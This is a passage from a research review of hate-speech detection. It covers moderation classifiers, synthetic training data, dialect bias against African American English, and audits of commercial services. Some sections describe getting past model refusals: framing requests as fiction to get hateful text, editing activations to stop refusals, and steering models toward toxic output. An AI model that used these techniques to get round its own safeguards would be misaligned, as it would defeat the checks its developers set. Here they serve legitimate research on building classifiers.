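Some of GPT-5.1's false positives may come from a difference in how hate was defined. Its prompt counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement. The annotators also disagreed with one another. Of the 423 hateful tweets for which Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues report individual votes, 103 were called hateful by all three annotators and 169 by only one. The lead author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful,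 so the final labels are more consistent than the votes. Even so, a detector as good as a typical annotator would score well below the maximum on this test.

OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.1. They may not fail as badly, but there seem to be no published results for them on a random sample of posts.

### The cost of relying on people

A detector that is too inaccurate to delete posts can still decide which ones a person should read first. In the 2026 study, about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The share of posts that people must review to catch a given share of hate is:

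share reviewed = recall × prevalence ÷ precision

In HateDay, catching more than 80% of hate meant reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, which for English alone is 5.1 million tweets a day. At a prevalence of 0.7%, reviewers would read about 18 tweets for every hateful one they found. Reviewing only 1% of tweets would catch between 20% and 40% of the hate in most samples. Turkish was the worst case, with only 40% of the hate caught by reviewing 10% of tweets.

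Better training data reduces this workload. The NaijaHate team estimated that, with a model trained on Nigerian tweets, reviewing 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, would catch 60% of hateful tweets. Reviewing ten times as many would catch only 76%.

Platforms can also prioritise posts that many people will see. About two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the 2026 study received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11% of them received 80% of the engagement. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues estimated that preventing 80% of engagement with hate in all eight languages would cost between 1.3% and 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, depending on how fast reviewers work and whether one or three of them read each tweet. Catching 80% of all hateful tweets would cost roughly twice as much. These estimates cover wages but not management or training, and they assume that reviewers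 act before the posts spread. They also rely on public detectors, whereas platforms have private ones, user reports and account histories, which might reduce the work.

### OpenAI's moderation system of 2022

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found that classifiers trained on public datasets did badly on the traffic to OpenAI's language models. The public examples were mostly short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while users' prompts were much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. An early version of OpenAI's own classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because so many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

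The team compared three training sets. The first had about 90,000 public examples, some from academic datasets and some from web pages that OpenAI's annotators labelled. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third added 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's own traffic. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (essentially average precision) on text from that traffic.

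| Category | Public data | With synthetic data added | With labelled traffic added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Violence | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

The labelled traffic improved every category more than the synthetic examples did, although it contained fewer examples. Its text was more suitable and its labels followed OpenAI's own definitions, but the experiment does not show how much each of these contributed.

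The scores are not comparable with those on HateDay. The test set had about 5,500 examples. Only 0.17% of OpenAI's randomly chosen traffic was hateful, so a random test set of that size would contain about nine hateful examples. The team probably included extra harmful ones.

Harmful examples were hard to find, so the team also used active learning to choose what to label. It labelled some traffic at random, some that the current model scored as harmful, and some for which its prediction was uncertain. About 40% of the examples chosen this way were harmful in some category, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. After three rounds of labelling, models trained on these examples outperformed models trained on randomly chosen ones in every category.

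Markov and colleagues also tried using unlabelled traffic. In domain-adversarial training, one part of the network is trained to distinguish public text from OpenAI's traffic, while the rest is trained to represent the two so similarly that the first part cannot. When only the public text was labelled, this raised the score for self-harm from 0.06 to 0.28 and for hate from 0.42 to 0.49. Once the training set included labelled traffic, the method barely changed the self-harm score and slightly lowered the hate score. Making two kinds of text look alike to a model can evidently discard information the model needs to recognise harm.

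The system's own training data was narrow. Only about 5% of the examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the system on those languages. The team also could not make up for missing examples just by generating more. When it generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones, and took their labels from the prompts without checking them, the model got worse.

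## Synthetic training data and the loss of variety

OpenAI's team generated training examples because real ones were hard to find, and developers still do so for that reason. Hateful posts are rare on an ordinary platform, and harmful replies from chatbots are becoming rare too. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, call the second shortage a paradox because, as developers make language models safer, the models produce fewer harmful replies, which leaves fewer examples for training classifiers to catch the rest.

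Generated text is also cheap. A company that wants a guard model for its own rules may have no labelled examples, and Mazza and Levi give the cost of labelling as a main reason to generate them. Zhang and colleagues generated 791,283 usable texts for PersonaHate, their synthetic hate-speech dataset, for about $120 in fees and 40 hours of GPU time. Language models and moderation tools then labelled the texts in about 80 hours. Labelling them by hand would have required people to read about 110,000 hateful texts, which is distressing.

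Older methods of generating synthetic text often produced near-duplicates, according to *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026). Language models write far more fluently, but their output can still be much less varied than what people post.

### How generated text loses variety

Because a language model produces likely text, most of its answers to a request repeated a thousand times will be variations on a few typical ones, an effect known as mode collapse. Zhang's team measured this by asking GPT-4o-mini for negative statements about 34 identity groups, first directly and then in the voice of many characters. The average distance between texts, on an embedding measure like those described earlier, was 0.42 for the direct requests and 0.58 with the characters.

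A high diversity score does not always mean better data. In HateBenchSet, the older machine-written benchmark, GPT-4's texts about each group score 0.37 on this kind of measure, while those from OPT, an early open model, score 0.76. Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-4's texts as coherent but formulaic, while OPT's include incomplete sentences and leftover pieces of the prompt. These fragments differ greatly from one another, so they raise the score without adding much that is useful for training a classifier.

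Refusals also remove variety. When Zhang's team asked three commercial models directly for hateful text, the models refused 96% to 100% of requests. Presenting the task as fiction, with a character to speak the lines, cut refusals to 30% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88% for Claude 3 Haiku. The table shows the effect on the full dataset, where all eight generators received the same 155,380 prompts. The last column is calculated from the others.

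| Generator | Prompts with a usable answer | Usable texts judged hateful | Share of all hateful texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
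| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 26.3% |

The three commercial models wrote only about 5% of the hateful texts. The eight generators count as 5.8 for hateful text under the effective-number formula. Even GPT-4o-mini, which answered most of the prompts, rarely wrote anything that the judges considered hateful. A developer who used only that model would get plenty of text but few examples of serious abuse.

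A generator sometimes produces none of the requested training data. In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) could not get Llama 2 to write any offensive text in Danish.

Different generators also produce similar text, so using eight of them does not give eight times the variety. Zhang and colleagues divided the space of generated texts into regions and recorded which generator's text was closest to each. Claude 3 Haiku wrote 2.4% of the texts, but its texts were closest to 5.8% of the regions, so it added more variety than its small output suggests. Removing any one generator changed the fill distance by only 3% to 8%, so the others covered most of the same space.

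The last loss of variety comes when developers filter the generated text. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, generated hate speech with GPT-2, an early language model, and kept only texts that a BERT classifier trained on the original human-labelled data gave a hate score of at least 0.7. The filter removed about two-thirds of the texts. Many of these were presumably harmless, but the filter would also have removed any kind of hate that BERT had not yet learned to recognise, which a new classifier needs in its training data.

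Language models used as judges can cause the same problem. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models favour their own output. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that further training weakens this preference, but weakens it least when the training text comes from a single generator. That study tested general language models, not classifiers.

A guard model's accuracy depends on how the developer sets up the label check. The check that Mazza and Levi found so valuable is a debate in which one copy of the model defends each label and two other copies must agree with it. When one model criticised and revised its own examples instead, the resulting guard model was only 53% accurate, worse than with no check. The debate used only copies of GPT-5-mini, and it caught many mistakes but could not catch one that every copy would make.

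### One swear word, 15,413 times

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested whether machine-written abuse could replace human-written abuse in training data for detoxification, the task of rewriting a toxic sentence politely while keeping its meaning. Models learn this task from pairs of sentences, one toxic and one neutral. The researchers took neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a human-made dataset of such pairs, and had five language models write toxic versions. The team had altered the models' internal activations to stop them refusing, so refusals can't explain the results.

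They then trained the same rewriting model on each set of pairs and tested it on human-written toxic sentences. The joint score in the table combines politeness, preservation of meaning and fluency.

| Source of the toxic sentences | Distinct insults in training data | Distinct insults left in the rewritten test set | Joint score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 390 | 34 | 0.481 |
| Cogito v1 8B | 310 | 36 | 0.459 |
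| Qwen3 32B | 367 | 36 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 72B | 293 | 37 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3 8B | 342 | 45 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3 8B | 320 | 45 | 0.428 |

Every synthetic set did worse than the human one, by 5% to 11% when the generators started from ParaDetox's neutral sentences and by 25% to 33% when they started from negative film reviews.

Pletenev and colleagues blame the lower scores on the generators' narrow vocabulary. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The repetition is clear, but the evidence that it caused the lower scores is weaker. Across the ten synthetic datasets, the number of distinct insults in the training data barely correlates with the number left in the test set (about 0.1). Qwen3 32B also produced better training data than Llama 3 8B from both kinds of source text, although Llama's most common swear word appeared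 only 8,223 times.

Other differences probably contributed. Adding abuse to film reviews often changed their meaning, and the score for preserving meaning fell sharply in that experiment. The human training data also came from the same dataset as the test data, which gave it an advantage.

The study applies only indirectly to classifiers. A rewriting model has to find and replace every insult, so one unfamiliar word can spoil the rewrite, whereas a classifier needs only enough evidence to flag the sentence, and its original training on general text may have included the word. But if a repetitive generator uses one swear word in most of the toxic examples, and few of the harmless ones contain it, the word becomes a shortcut feature. The classifier may then flag friendly swearing and miss abuse that contains no swear words.

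### PersonaHate

PersonaHate is the best evidence that generated text can be varied enough to train a good hate-speech classifier. To vary the speakers, Zhang and colleagues began with posts from 2016 to 2019 on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extremism. They kept long posts that Perspective had scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity and had GPT-4o describe each one's likely author. After removing near-duplicates, they had 257,473 descriptions, or personas. They added 200,000 more from PersonaHub, a general collection covering many occupations and backgrounds.

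They chose 2,285 personas from this pool by repeatedly taking the one farthest from those already chosen. This gave a fill distance of 0.69, compared with 0.78 for random selection. They combined each persona with each of the 34 identity groups and asked every generator for two short monologues, one expressing positive views of the group and one negative. The positive monologues put group names in harmless text, which makes a classifier less likely to treat a name alone as a sign of harm.

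Six judges then voted on whether each text was hateful. Two were moderation tools, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service. The other four, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 2 9B, had also generated texts. A text counted as hateful if it got at least four votes. The 87,602 texts with two or three votes therefore counted as harmless, and made up about 13% of the harmless pool. If some of these contain veiled hate that too few judges recognised, a classifier trained on them learns to let it through. On the 400 texts that people also labelled, the judges matched the human majority 87% of the time.

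For training, the team took up to 1,000 hateful texts per group and an equal number of harmless ones, 67,452 in all. After training on this set, DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, averaged an F1 of 77.5% on the four benchmarks from Zhang's audit. LFTW-RoBERTa, an existing detector trained on hate speech collected in four rounds, averaged 75.2%. The lead comes entirely from HateBenchSet, which language models wrote. On the three human-written benchmarks, the two detectors are level, at 73.7% and 73.8%. Matching an established detector without human-written training examples is still a strong result.

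Zhang's team also tested whether variety or quantity was responsible, by training DeBERTa-v3 on smaller sets that differed in the number of generators and groups. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over five runs. The last column leaves out HateBenchSet and is calculated from the separate scores.

| Training texts | Generators | Groups | All four benchmarks | Three human-written benchmarks |
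| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 | 58.1 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 70.8 | 65.9 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 76.4 | 72.3 |

With 2,000 texts, using all the generators and groups instead of one of each raised the average by 8.1 points. The varied set of 2,000 did as well as 10,000 texts about five groups, all from one generator. The improvement was slightly larger on the human-written benchmarks, so the extra variety did not only help the model recognise machine-written prose. However, more than half of the overall gain came from Davidson's tweets, where F1 rose from 48.5% to 66.9%.

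Adding generators improved results more than adding groups did. At 2,000 texts, going from one generator to eight added 6.3 points, and then going from one group to 34 added 1.8. At 10,000 texts, the same changes added 4.0 and 2.3 points. The size of the generator effect depends partly on which model served as the single generator, since any mixture would look good compared with a poor one.

These figures come from the paper's results table. The body of the paper has different ones, including a gain of only 1.7 points at 2,000 texts. The table is more likely to be right because it matches the gains of 8.1 and 3.9 points in the paper's significance tests.

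Zhang and colleagues also report a gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups, but that estimate is much too high. They compared a model trained on 2,000 texts about one group with a model trained on 10,000 texts about 34 groups, so the second also had five times as much data. With the number of texts fixed at 10,000, the gain from increasing the number of groups from 5 to 34 was 2.3 points.

A similar problem affects their test on groups that detectors handle badly. They trained a small Qwen model separately on about 2,000 texts for each of 12 groups, and average F1 on those groups was 55.6%. Training on the full set raised it to 79.9%. They attribute the gain to patterns of hate that carry over between groups. That may well be part of the reason, but the full set was also more than thirty times as large. Training on 2,000 texts spread over all 34 groups would have been a fairer comparison.

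Adding more groups didn't steadily improve scores in the larger experiments either. With all eight generators, 10,000 texts about five groups scored 76.4%, but 20,000 texts about ten groups scored 74.3% and 34,000 about seventeen scored 75.6%. The choice of groups may matter more than the number. The advantage of using multiple generators also looks smaller at this scale, since 51,000 texts from one generator scored 76.5%, only about a point below the full set from all eight.

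PersonaHate is uniform in ways that these experiments did not vary. All the texts are short speeches in English by someone giving private opinions about a group. Their median length is more than 400 characters, well over the 280 allowed in a standard tweet. A classifier trained on them gets few examples of replies, quotations or arguments between users. More than half of the personas come from one forum, 4chan, and were selected using Perspective's definition of an identity attack. The 4chan personas produced hateful text three times as often as the general ones (21% against 7%), but their text was less varied.

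### Steering a model towards harmful text

Deshpande and colleagues tried to get varied harmful text by changing the generator's internal state instead of its prompt. In activation steering, a developer runs a model on contrasting examples, such as toxic and harmless text, and uses the difference in its internal activations to find a direction v that corresponds to toxicity. While the model writes, the developer adds some of that direction to its activations h:

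h ← h + λv

The number λ sets the strength. The method is appealing for safety data because it needs few examples. Deshpande's team used 128 pairs for each of four faults: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source document.

In seven of eight combinations of model and fault, diversity across the set of generated texts fell as steering strength (λ) rose. Diversity within individual texts fell much less, so a person who read only a few of them might not notice that the set had become repetitive.

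The team then replaced the faulty examples in real training data with steered ones, trained a detector on the result, and tested it on real text. They compared it with a detector trained on examples from ordinary prompting. Steering produced the better detector in 29 of 112 runs, but never for toxicity, the fault closest to content moderation. The abstract's figure of 41 out of 136 runs includes a follow-up experiment on unfaithfulness, where steering at a single layer of the network did better in 12 of 24 runs.

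Text that displayed the fault more strongly was not reliably better for training. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, more successful steering tended to produce worse detectors (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). Deshpande and colleagues recommend a score that combines steering success, coherence and diversity. In the main experiment, this score correlated positively with detector performance for every fault, but the correlation was never above 0.49.

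Diversity accounted for only part of the correlation. For sycophancy, success and coherence alone gave a correlation of 0.38, and adding diversity changed it to between 0.35 and 0.43, depending on the measure. For unfaithfulness, adding diversity raised the correlation from −0.05 to at most 0.27. The single-layer follow-up gave correlations of 0.62 to 0.65, but it covered one fault and one method. The main experiment had 28 runs per fault, so none of these numbers is precise. Diversity seems worth checking, but a developer could not rely on it to choose the best dataset.

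### Many generators, one family of judges

Some developers now use far more than eight generators. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, describes guard models that detect attacks on AI agents, such as attempts to steal passwords or run destructive commands. The SingGuard team gave definitions of 185 risks to 74 open models. For each risk, a generator wrote dangerous requests or replies and paired each one with a harmless text in similar wording, so that wording alone would not show which was dangerous. In a second round, the team kept about 1,000 examples per risk, balanced across the generators.

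The rest of the process is much less varied. One Qwen model labelled every example, and the team discarded those where its label disagreed with the generator's. A larger Qwen model then checked the remaining examples, and the team again discarded disagreements. The guard models are built on Qwen too. Seventy-four models influenced the wording, but any example that both Qwen judges misunderstood in the same way either was discarded or kept the wrong label. A single translation model supplied the text in the 132 languages other than English.

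The largest SingGuard model has an F1 of 97.0% on the team's own benchmark of requests and 91.3% on a benchmark adapted from five public datasets. Recall barely changes, but the false positive rate, inferred from the published figures, rises from about 4% to about 33%. The harmless examples in the second benchmark seem to be hard for every system (Llama Guard 3 flagged about half of them), so this rise is not clear evidence of narrow training data.

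The SingGuard team did not test the model with fewer generators, so the value of having 74 is unknown. They did compare the two rounds of generation, and found that by that stage more text from the same generators added almost nothing. For the largest model, training on the second round alone gave an F1 of 91.4% on the public data, while training on both rounds, with about twice as many examples, gave 91.3%.

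### When generated text widens a corpus

Generated text tends to narrow a corpus when it replaces human examples or closely imitates a few of them. Several variations on one post contain less new information than the same number of separate posts. Møller and colleagues tested this kind of imitation on ten text-classification tasks. They added either more human-labelled texts or generated ones to a small human-labelled set. GPT-4 or Llama 2 produced the generated texts by writing nine variations on each original. The human texts gave better results for detecting condescension and offensive Danish posts.

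The generated texts did better on a task with 13 emotions, some of which the original data barely covered. To balance the classes, the team had the generators write extra examples of the rare emotions. The same approach could help a guard model with a category such as suicide and self-harm, which Llama Guard's original dataset also barely covered.

A generator can also add words from outside the dataset. Wullach and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on five hate-speech datasets, and its output included many hateful words missing from those datasets, such as "barbarians" and "commies". GPT-2 had presumably learned them from the web text in its original training data. The team trained classifiers on four of the datasets plus 240,000 generated texts, then tested them on the fifth. On Founta's tweets, BERT's F1 for hate rose from 51% to 56%.

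On the SemEval tweets, the F1 score rose from 53% to 66%, but that improvement is misleading because recall rose from 44% to 93% while precision fell from 67% to 51%. About 40% of those tweets are hateful, so the false positive rate must have risen from about 14% to about 60%. Half of the generated texts were hateful, a higher share than in any of the original datasets, so the classifier may simply have learned to label text as hateful more often.

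Two more recent studies also report gains from adding generated text to a small human dataset. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), adding social media comments that several models generated about different aspects of a topic brought a classifier close to the accuracy it had with the full human dataset. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports better hate-speech detection on four datasets when a language model guides the text generator.

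Generation can be especially useful for a new topic, before anyone has collected posts about it. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled texts on the six topics of the New-Wave Hate benchmark, and training on these texts raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on the benchmark from 61% to 77%. Some of this gain probably came from learning the benchmark's definition, which counts hostility over masks and vaccines as hate. That would also be useful to an operator that has just adopted such a policy.

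In all these cases, someone knew what was missing and could describe it to the generator. This works for a rare category, an omitted group or a new topic, but not for slang the generator has never seen or a kind of abuse that neither the developer nor the judge models recognise. Examples of these have to come from the platform, which may be why labelled traffic helped OpenAI's 2022 classifier more than synthetic examples did.

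## Dialects, reclaimed words and the people who label them

Real posts make good training data only if the people who label them understand them. In 2019, two research teams found that widely used hate-speech datasets did not meet this condition for African American English, which many Black Americans and some other people use.

### Two studies of African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined the Davidson and Founta tweets. Twitter accounts don't state the user's race, so the team used a detector that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. Its creators had trained it on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. The higher the estimate, the more likely annotators were to have labelled a tweet "offensive" in Davidson's dataset (a correlation of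 0.42) or "abusive" in Founta's (0.35).

The team then trained a classifier on each dataset. The table shows how often, in per cent, each classifier wrongly applied a label to held-out tweets that annotators had labelled differently. "White-aligned" tweets use words typical of areas with mostly white residents.

| Wrong label | Training data | African American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
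| Offensive | Davidson | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| Abusive | Founta | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| Harmless | Davidson | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Harmless | Founta | 4.2 | 30.5 |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%), but it misclassified 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. Because it misclassified only 5.7% of all the African American English tweets, those not labelled offensive can have made up no more than about 12% of them. The classifier's accuracy was high because it labelled nearly all of these tweets offensive, as the annotators had.

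The gap also appeared on tweets from outside the two datasets. The Davidson classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The gap was smaller when Sap and colleagues grouped authors by the race they reported in a survey, at 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This is probably because Black users often tweet in other kinds of English. The team acknowledges that reading these gaps as bias assumes the average tweet is equally offensive in each group.

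Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-count classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then ran each classifier on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in African American English and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The table shows how many times as often each classifier gave a label to tweets from the first group as to tweets from the second. A value of 1 means no difference. The last two columns include only tweets with a particular word.

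| Training data | Label | All tweets | With the n-word ending in "-a" | With "bitch" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | hate | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck | harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta | hate | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta | abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

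Most of the gaps shrink when every tweet contains the same word, and a few disappear or reverse. Part of the overall difference therefore comes from how often each group uses words that the classifiers associate with abuse. The Davidson classifier labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive and 6.5% of the second's, a gap of about 11 percentage points. Only about 4% of the first group's tweets contain either word in the table, so those two words explain at most 4 points of the gap, and the rest must come from other features of the tweets. Davidson and colleagues had no human labels for these tweets, so they could not tell how many of the flagged ones were harmless.

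Davidson and colleagues say African American English was over-represented in the Davidson dataset because some of the search terms were more common in that community's tweets. A count of tweets by dialect would have shown plenty of coverage, but the searches had mostly found tweets containing words that many annotators considered offensive.

The gap still exists in at least one more recent model. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) took an open BERT classifier trained on Jigsaw's competition data and ran it on 10,000 tweets in each variety. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. These tweets were also unlabelled, so the result doesn't show whether the false positive rates differed.

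### Telling annotators about the dialect

In the other part of their 2019 study, Sap and colleagues tested whether prompting annotators to think about a tweet's dialect or its author's race changed their judgements. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five judgements of each under three conditions, with different crowdworkers for each condition. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat this as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race directly.

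The workers answered two questions about each tweet. For tweets in African American English, the answers were as follows.

| What the workers knew | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. Since the tweets were the same, the change in labels must have come from what the workers knew or from how they wanted to appear. Sap and colleagues raise the second possibility, noting that people who are thinking about race may try not to seem prejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers were white.

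The experiment shows that some of the "offensive" labels in these datasets reflect missing context. It doesn't show which labels are correct, because it didn't use dialect speakers' judgments as a standard for comparison. Garg and colleagues also warn that prompting annotators in this way can strengthen their biases instead of suppressing them.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even with perfect labels, a classifier may learn to associate African American English with abuse. If the tweets that a keyword search collects in a dialect are mostly abusive, the classifier can learn to use the dialect itself as a shortcut for detecting abuse.

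### Reclaimed slurs

Context matters most for reclaimed slurs, where the same word can be an attack from one speaker and a sign of friendship from another. HateCheck includes 81 harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, and the four systems in its original tests correctly classified between 18.5% and 39.5% of them. The table shows the percentage of these sentences, and of some other HateCheck cases, that each system flagged. An accurate system would have a high percentage in the first column and low percentages in the others.

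| System | Slurs used hatefully | Reclaimed slurs | Harmless swearing | Counter-speech quoting hate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT trained on Davidson's tweets | 60 | 60 | 1 | 73 |
| BERT trained on Founta's tweets | 41 | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Perspective | 66 | 72 | 2 | 84 |
| SiftNinja, a commercial service | 50 | 81 | 0 | 20 |

All four systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones, so there is no sign that they can tell the two apart. This doesn't prove that they treat reclaimed uses more harshly, because the two tests may not use each slur equally often.

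The models handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contains many harmless examples of swearing but few of slurs used in solidarity. If so, more varied data could fill this gap.

Counter-speech is a reply that opposes hate, often by quoting it, as in "You have to stop calling them disgusting". Staff at campaign groups told Röttger and colleagues that moderation systems flag people who quote abusers to criticise them. The moderation system SiftNinja seems to avoid this mistake, but only because it flags very little besides slurs. It caught just 8% of explicit statements of hatred such as "I hate immigrants".

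The problem extends beyond single words. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, who measured the toxicity of tweets by well-known American drag queens. Many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade playful insults, which linguists call "mock impoliteness" and describe as a way of learning to cope with hostility. A white nationalist who writes politely about racial separation can get a low score.

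### An audit of five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* tested whether companies had fixed these known faults in the services they sell. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent the five services over five million queries. The texts came from Civil Comments, HateXplain (short posts, often with explicit abuse), ToxiGen (mostly implicit hate) and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (implied stereotypes written by people).

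The table shows errors on the two datasets that differ most, in per cent.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7 | 52 | 44 | 20 |
| Google Cloud | 39 | 36 | 77 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 16 | 64 | 61 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 33 | 41 | 9 |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 1 | 75 | 42 | 21 |

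OpenAI's figure of 33% is probably a mistake in the paper. About half of the ToxiGen texts are hateful, and the paper gives OpenAI's accuracy on the full set as 70%, which implies that the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

Every service flagged too many harmless texts in HateXplain, and most missed too many hateful ones in ToxiGen. The services also missed between 22% and 55% of the hateful texts when people had written the implied stereotypes, so ToxiGen's artificial text is not the only cause of the misses.

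Changing the threshold would reduce one problem but worsen the other. Hartmann and colleagues think that the services rely too much on explicit words, including the names of groups. When they replaced the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one and changed nothing else in the sentence, scores usually fell, most of all for terms such as "gay". But terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white". The auditors suspect that the services' training data has too few examples of hate against Latino people, which would also explain why some services miss so much of this hate.

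Two of the auditors read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% for OpenAI, 6% for Amazon, 4% for Microsoft and none for Google or Perspective. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the false negatives, and another 8% to 15% referred to a group by an unusual name that the service apparently didn't recognise.

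These percentages are shares of the errors, so they depend on how many texts of each kind the datasets contain. If a dataset has almost no reclaimed slurs, a service will make almost no errors on them, however badly it handles them. This may be why none of Perspective's errors here involve reclaimed slurs, although it flagged 72% of those in HateCheck. The audit therefore shows that counter-speech and reclaimed slurs still cause false positives in some commercial services, but not how often a service flags them.

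The auditors also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. They judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of each service's supposed misses were not hateful. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%. The services may have changed since 2024.

### Is it the dialect or just unfamiliar text?

Classifiers may make mistakes on a dialect just because they have seen too little of it. If so, any unusual text should cause similar errors. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this in *Not Safe for All*, using filters that check prompts for image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. As a control, they added random typos to each original prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was, measured with an embedding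 model.

The table shows the change in percentage points from the standard prompts for two of the filters. NSFW-T, an open classifier, flagged 15.6% of the harmless standard prompts. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30.0% of the harmful ones.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged: dialect | Typos only | OpenAI, harmful prompts caught: dialect | Typos only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
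| African American | +16.8 | 0.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| Singaporean (colloquial) | +5.7 | +0.4 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Indian | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Jamaican | −7.5 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −2.8 |

Typos had almost no effect on how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain its errors on African American and Chicano English. The typo test is less conclusive for OpenAI's service, where typos alone account for more than a third of the loss on African American English and about 60% on Jamaican English.

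The effect was close to zero for Indian English with both filters, and NSFW-T flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters react to particular features of some dialects rather than to non-standard grammar in general. For harmful prompts, though, the Indian English versions were nearly identical to the originals (embedding similarity of 0.97 out of 1), so OpenAI's filter had little to react to. The harmless prompts are a fairer test because their Indian and Singaporean versions were about equally far from the originals, yet only the Singaporean ones raised NSFW-T's false positives.

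A third filter, LatentGuard, flagged more prompts in African American English than in standard English. The rate was 15 percentage points higher for harmful prompts and 4 points higher for harmless ones. Kim and colleagues call the 15-point difference over-flagging, but the 4-point difference is better evidence of a penalty, because a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts.

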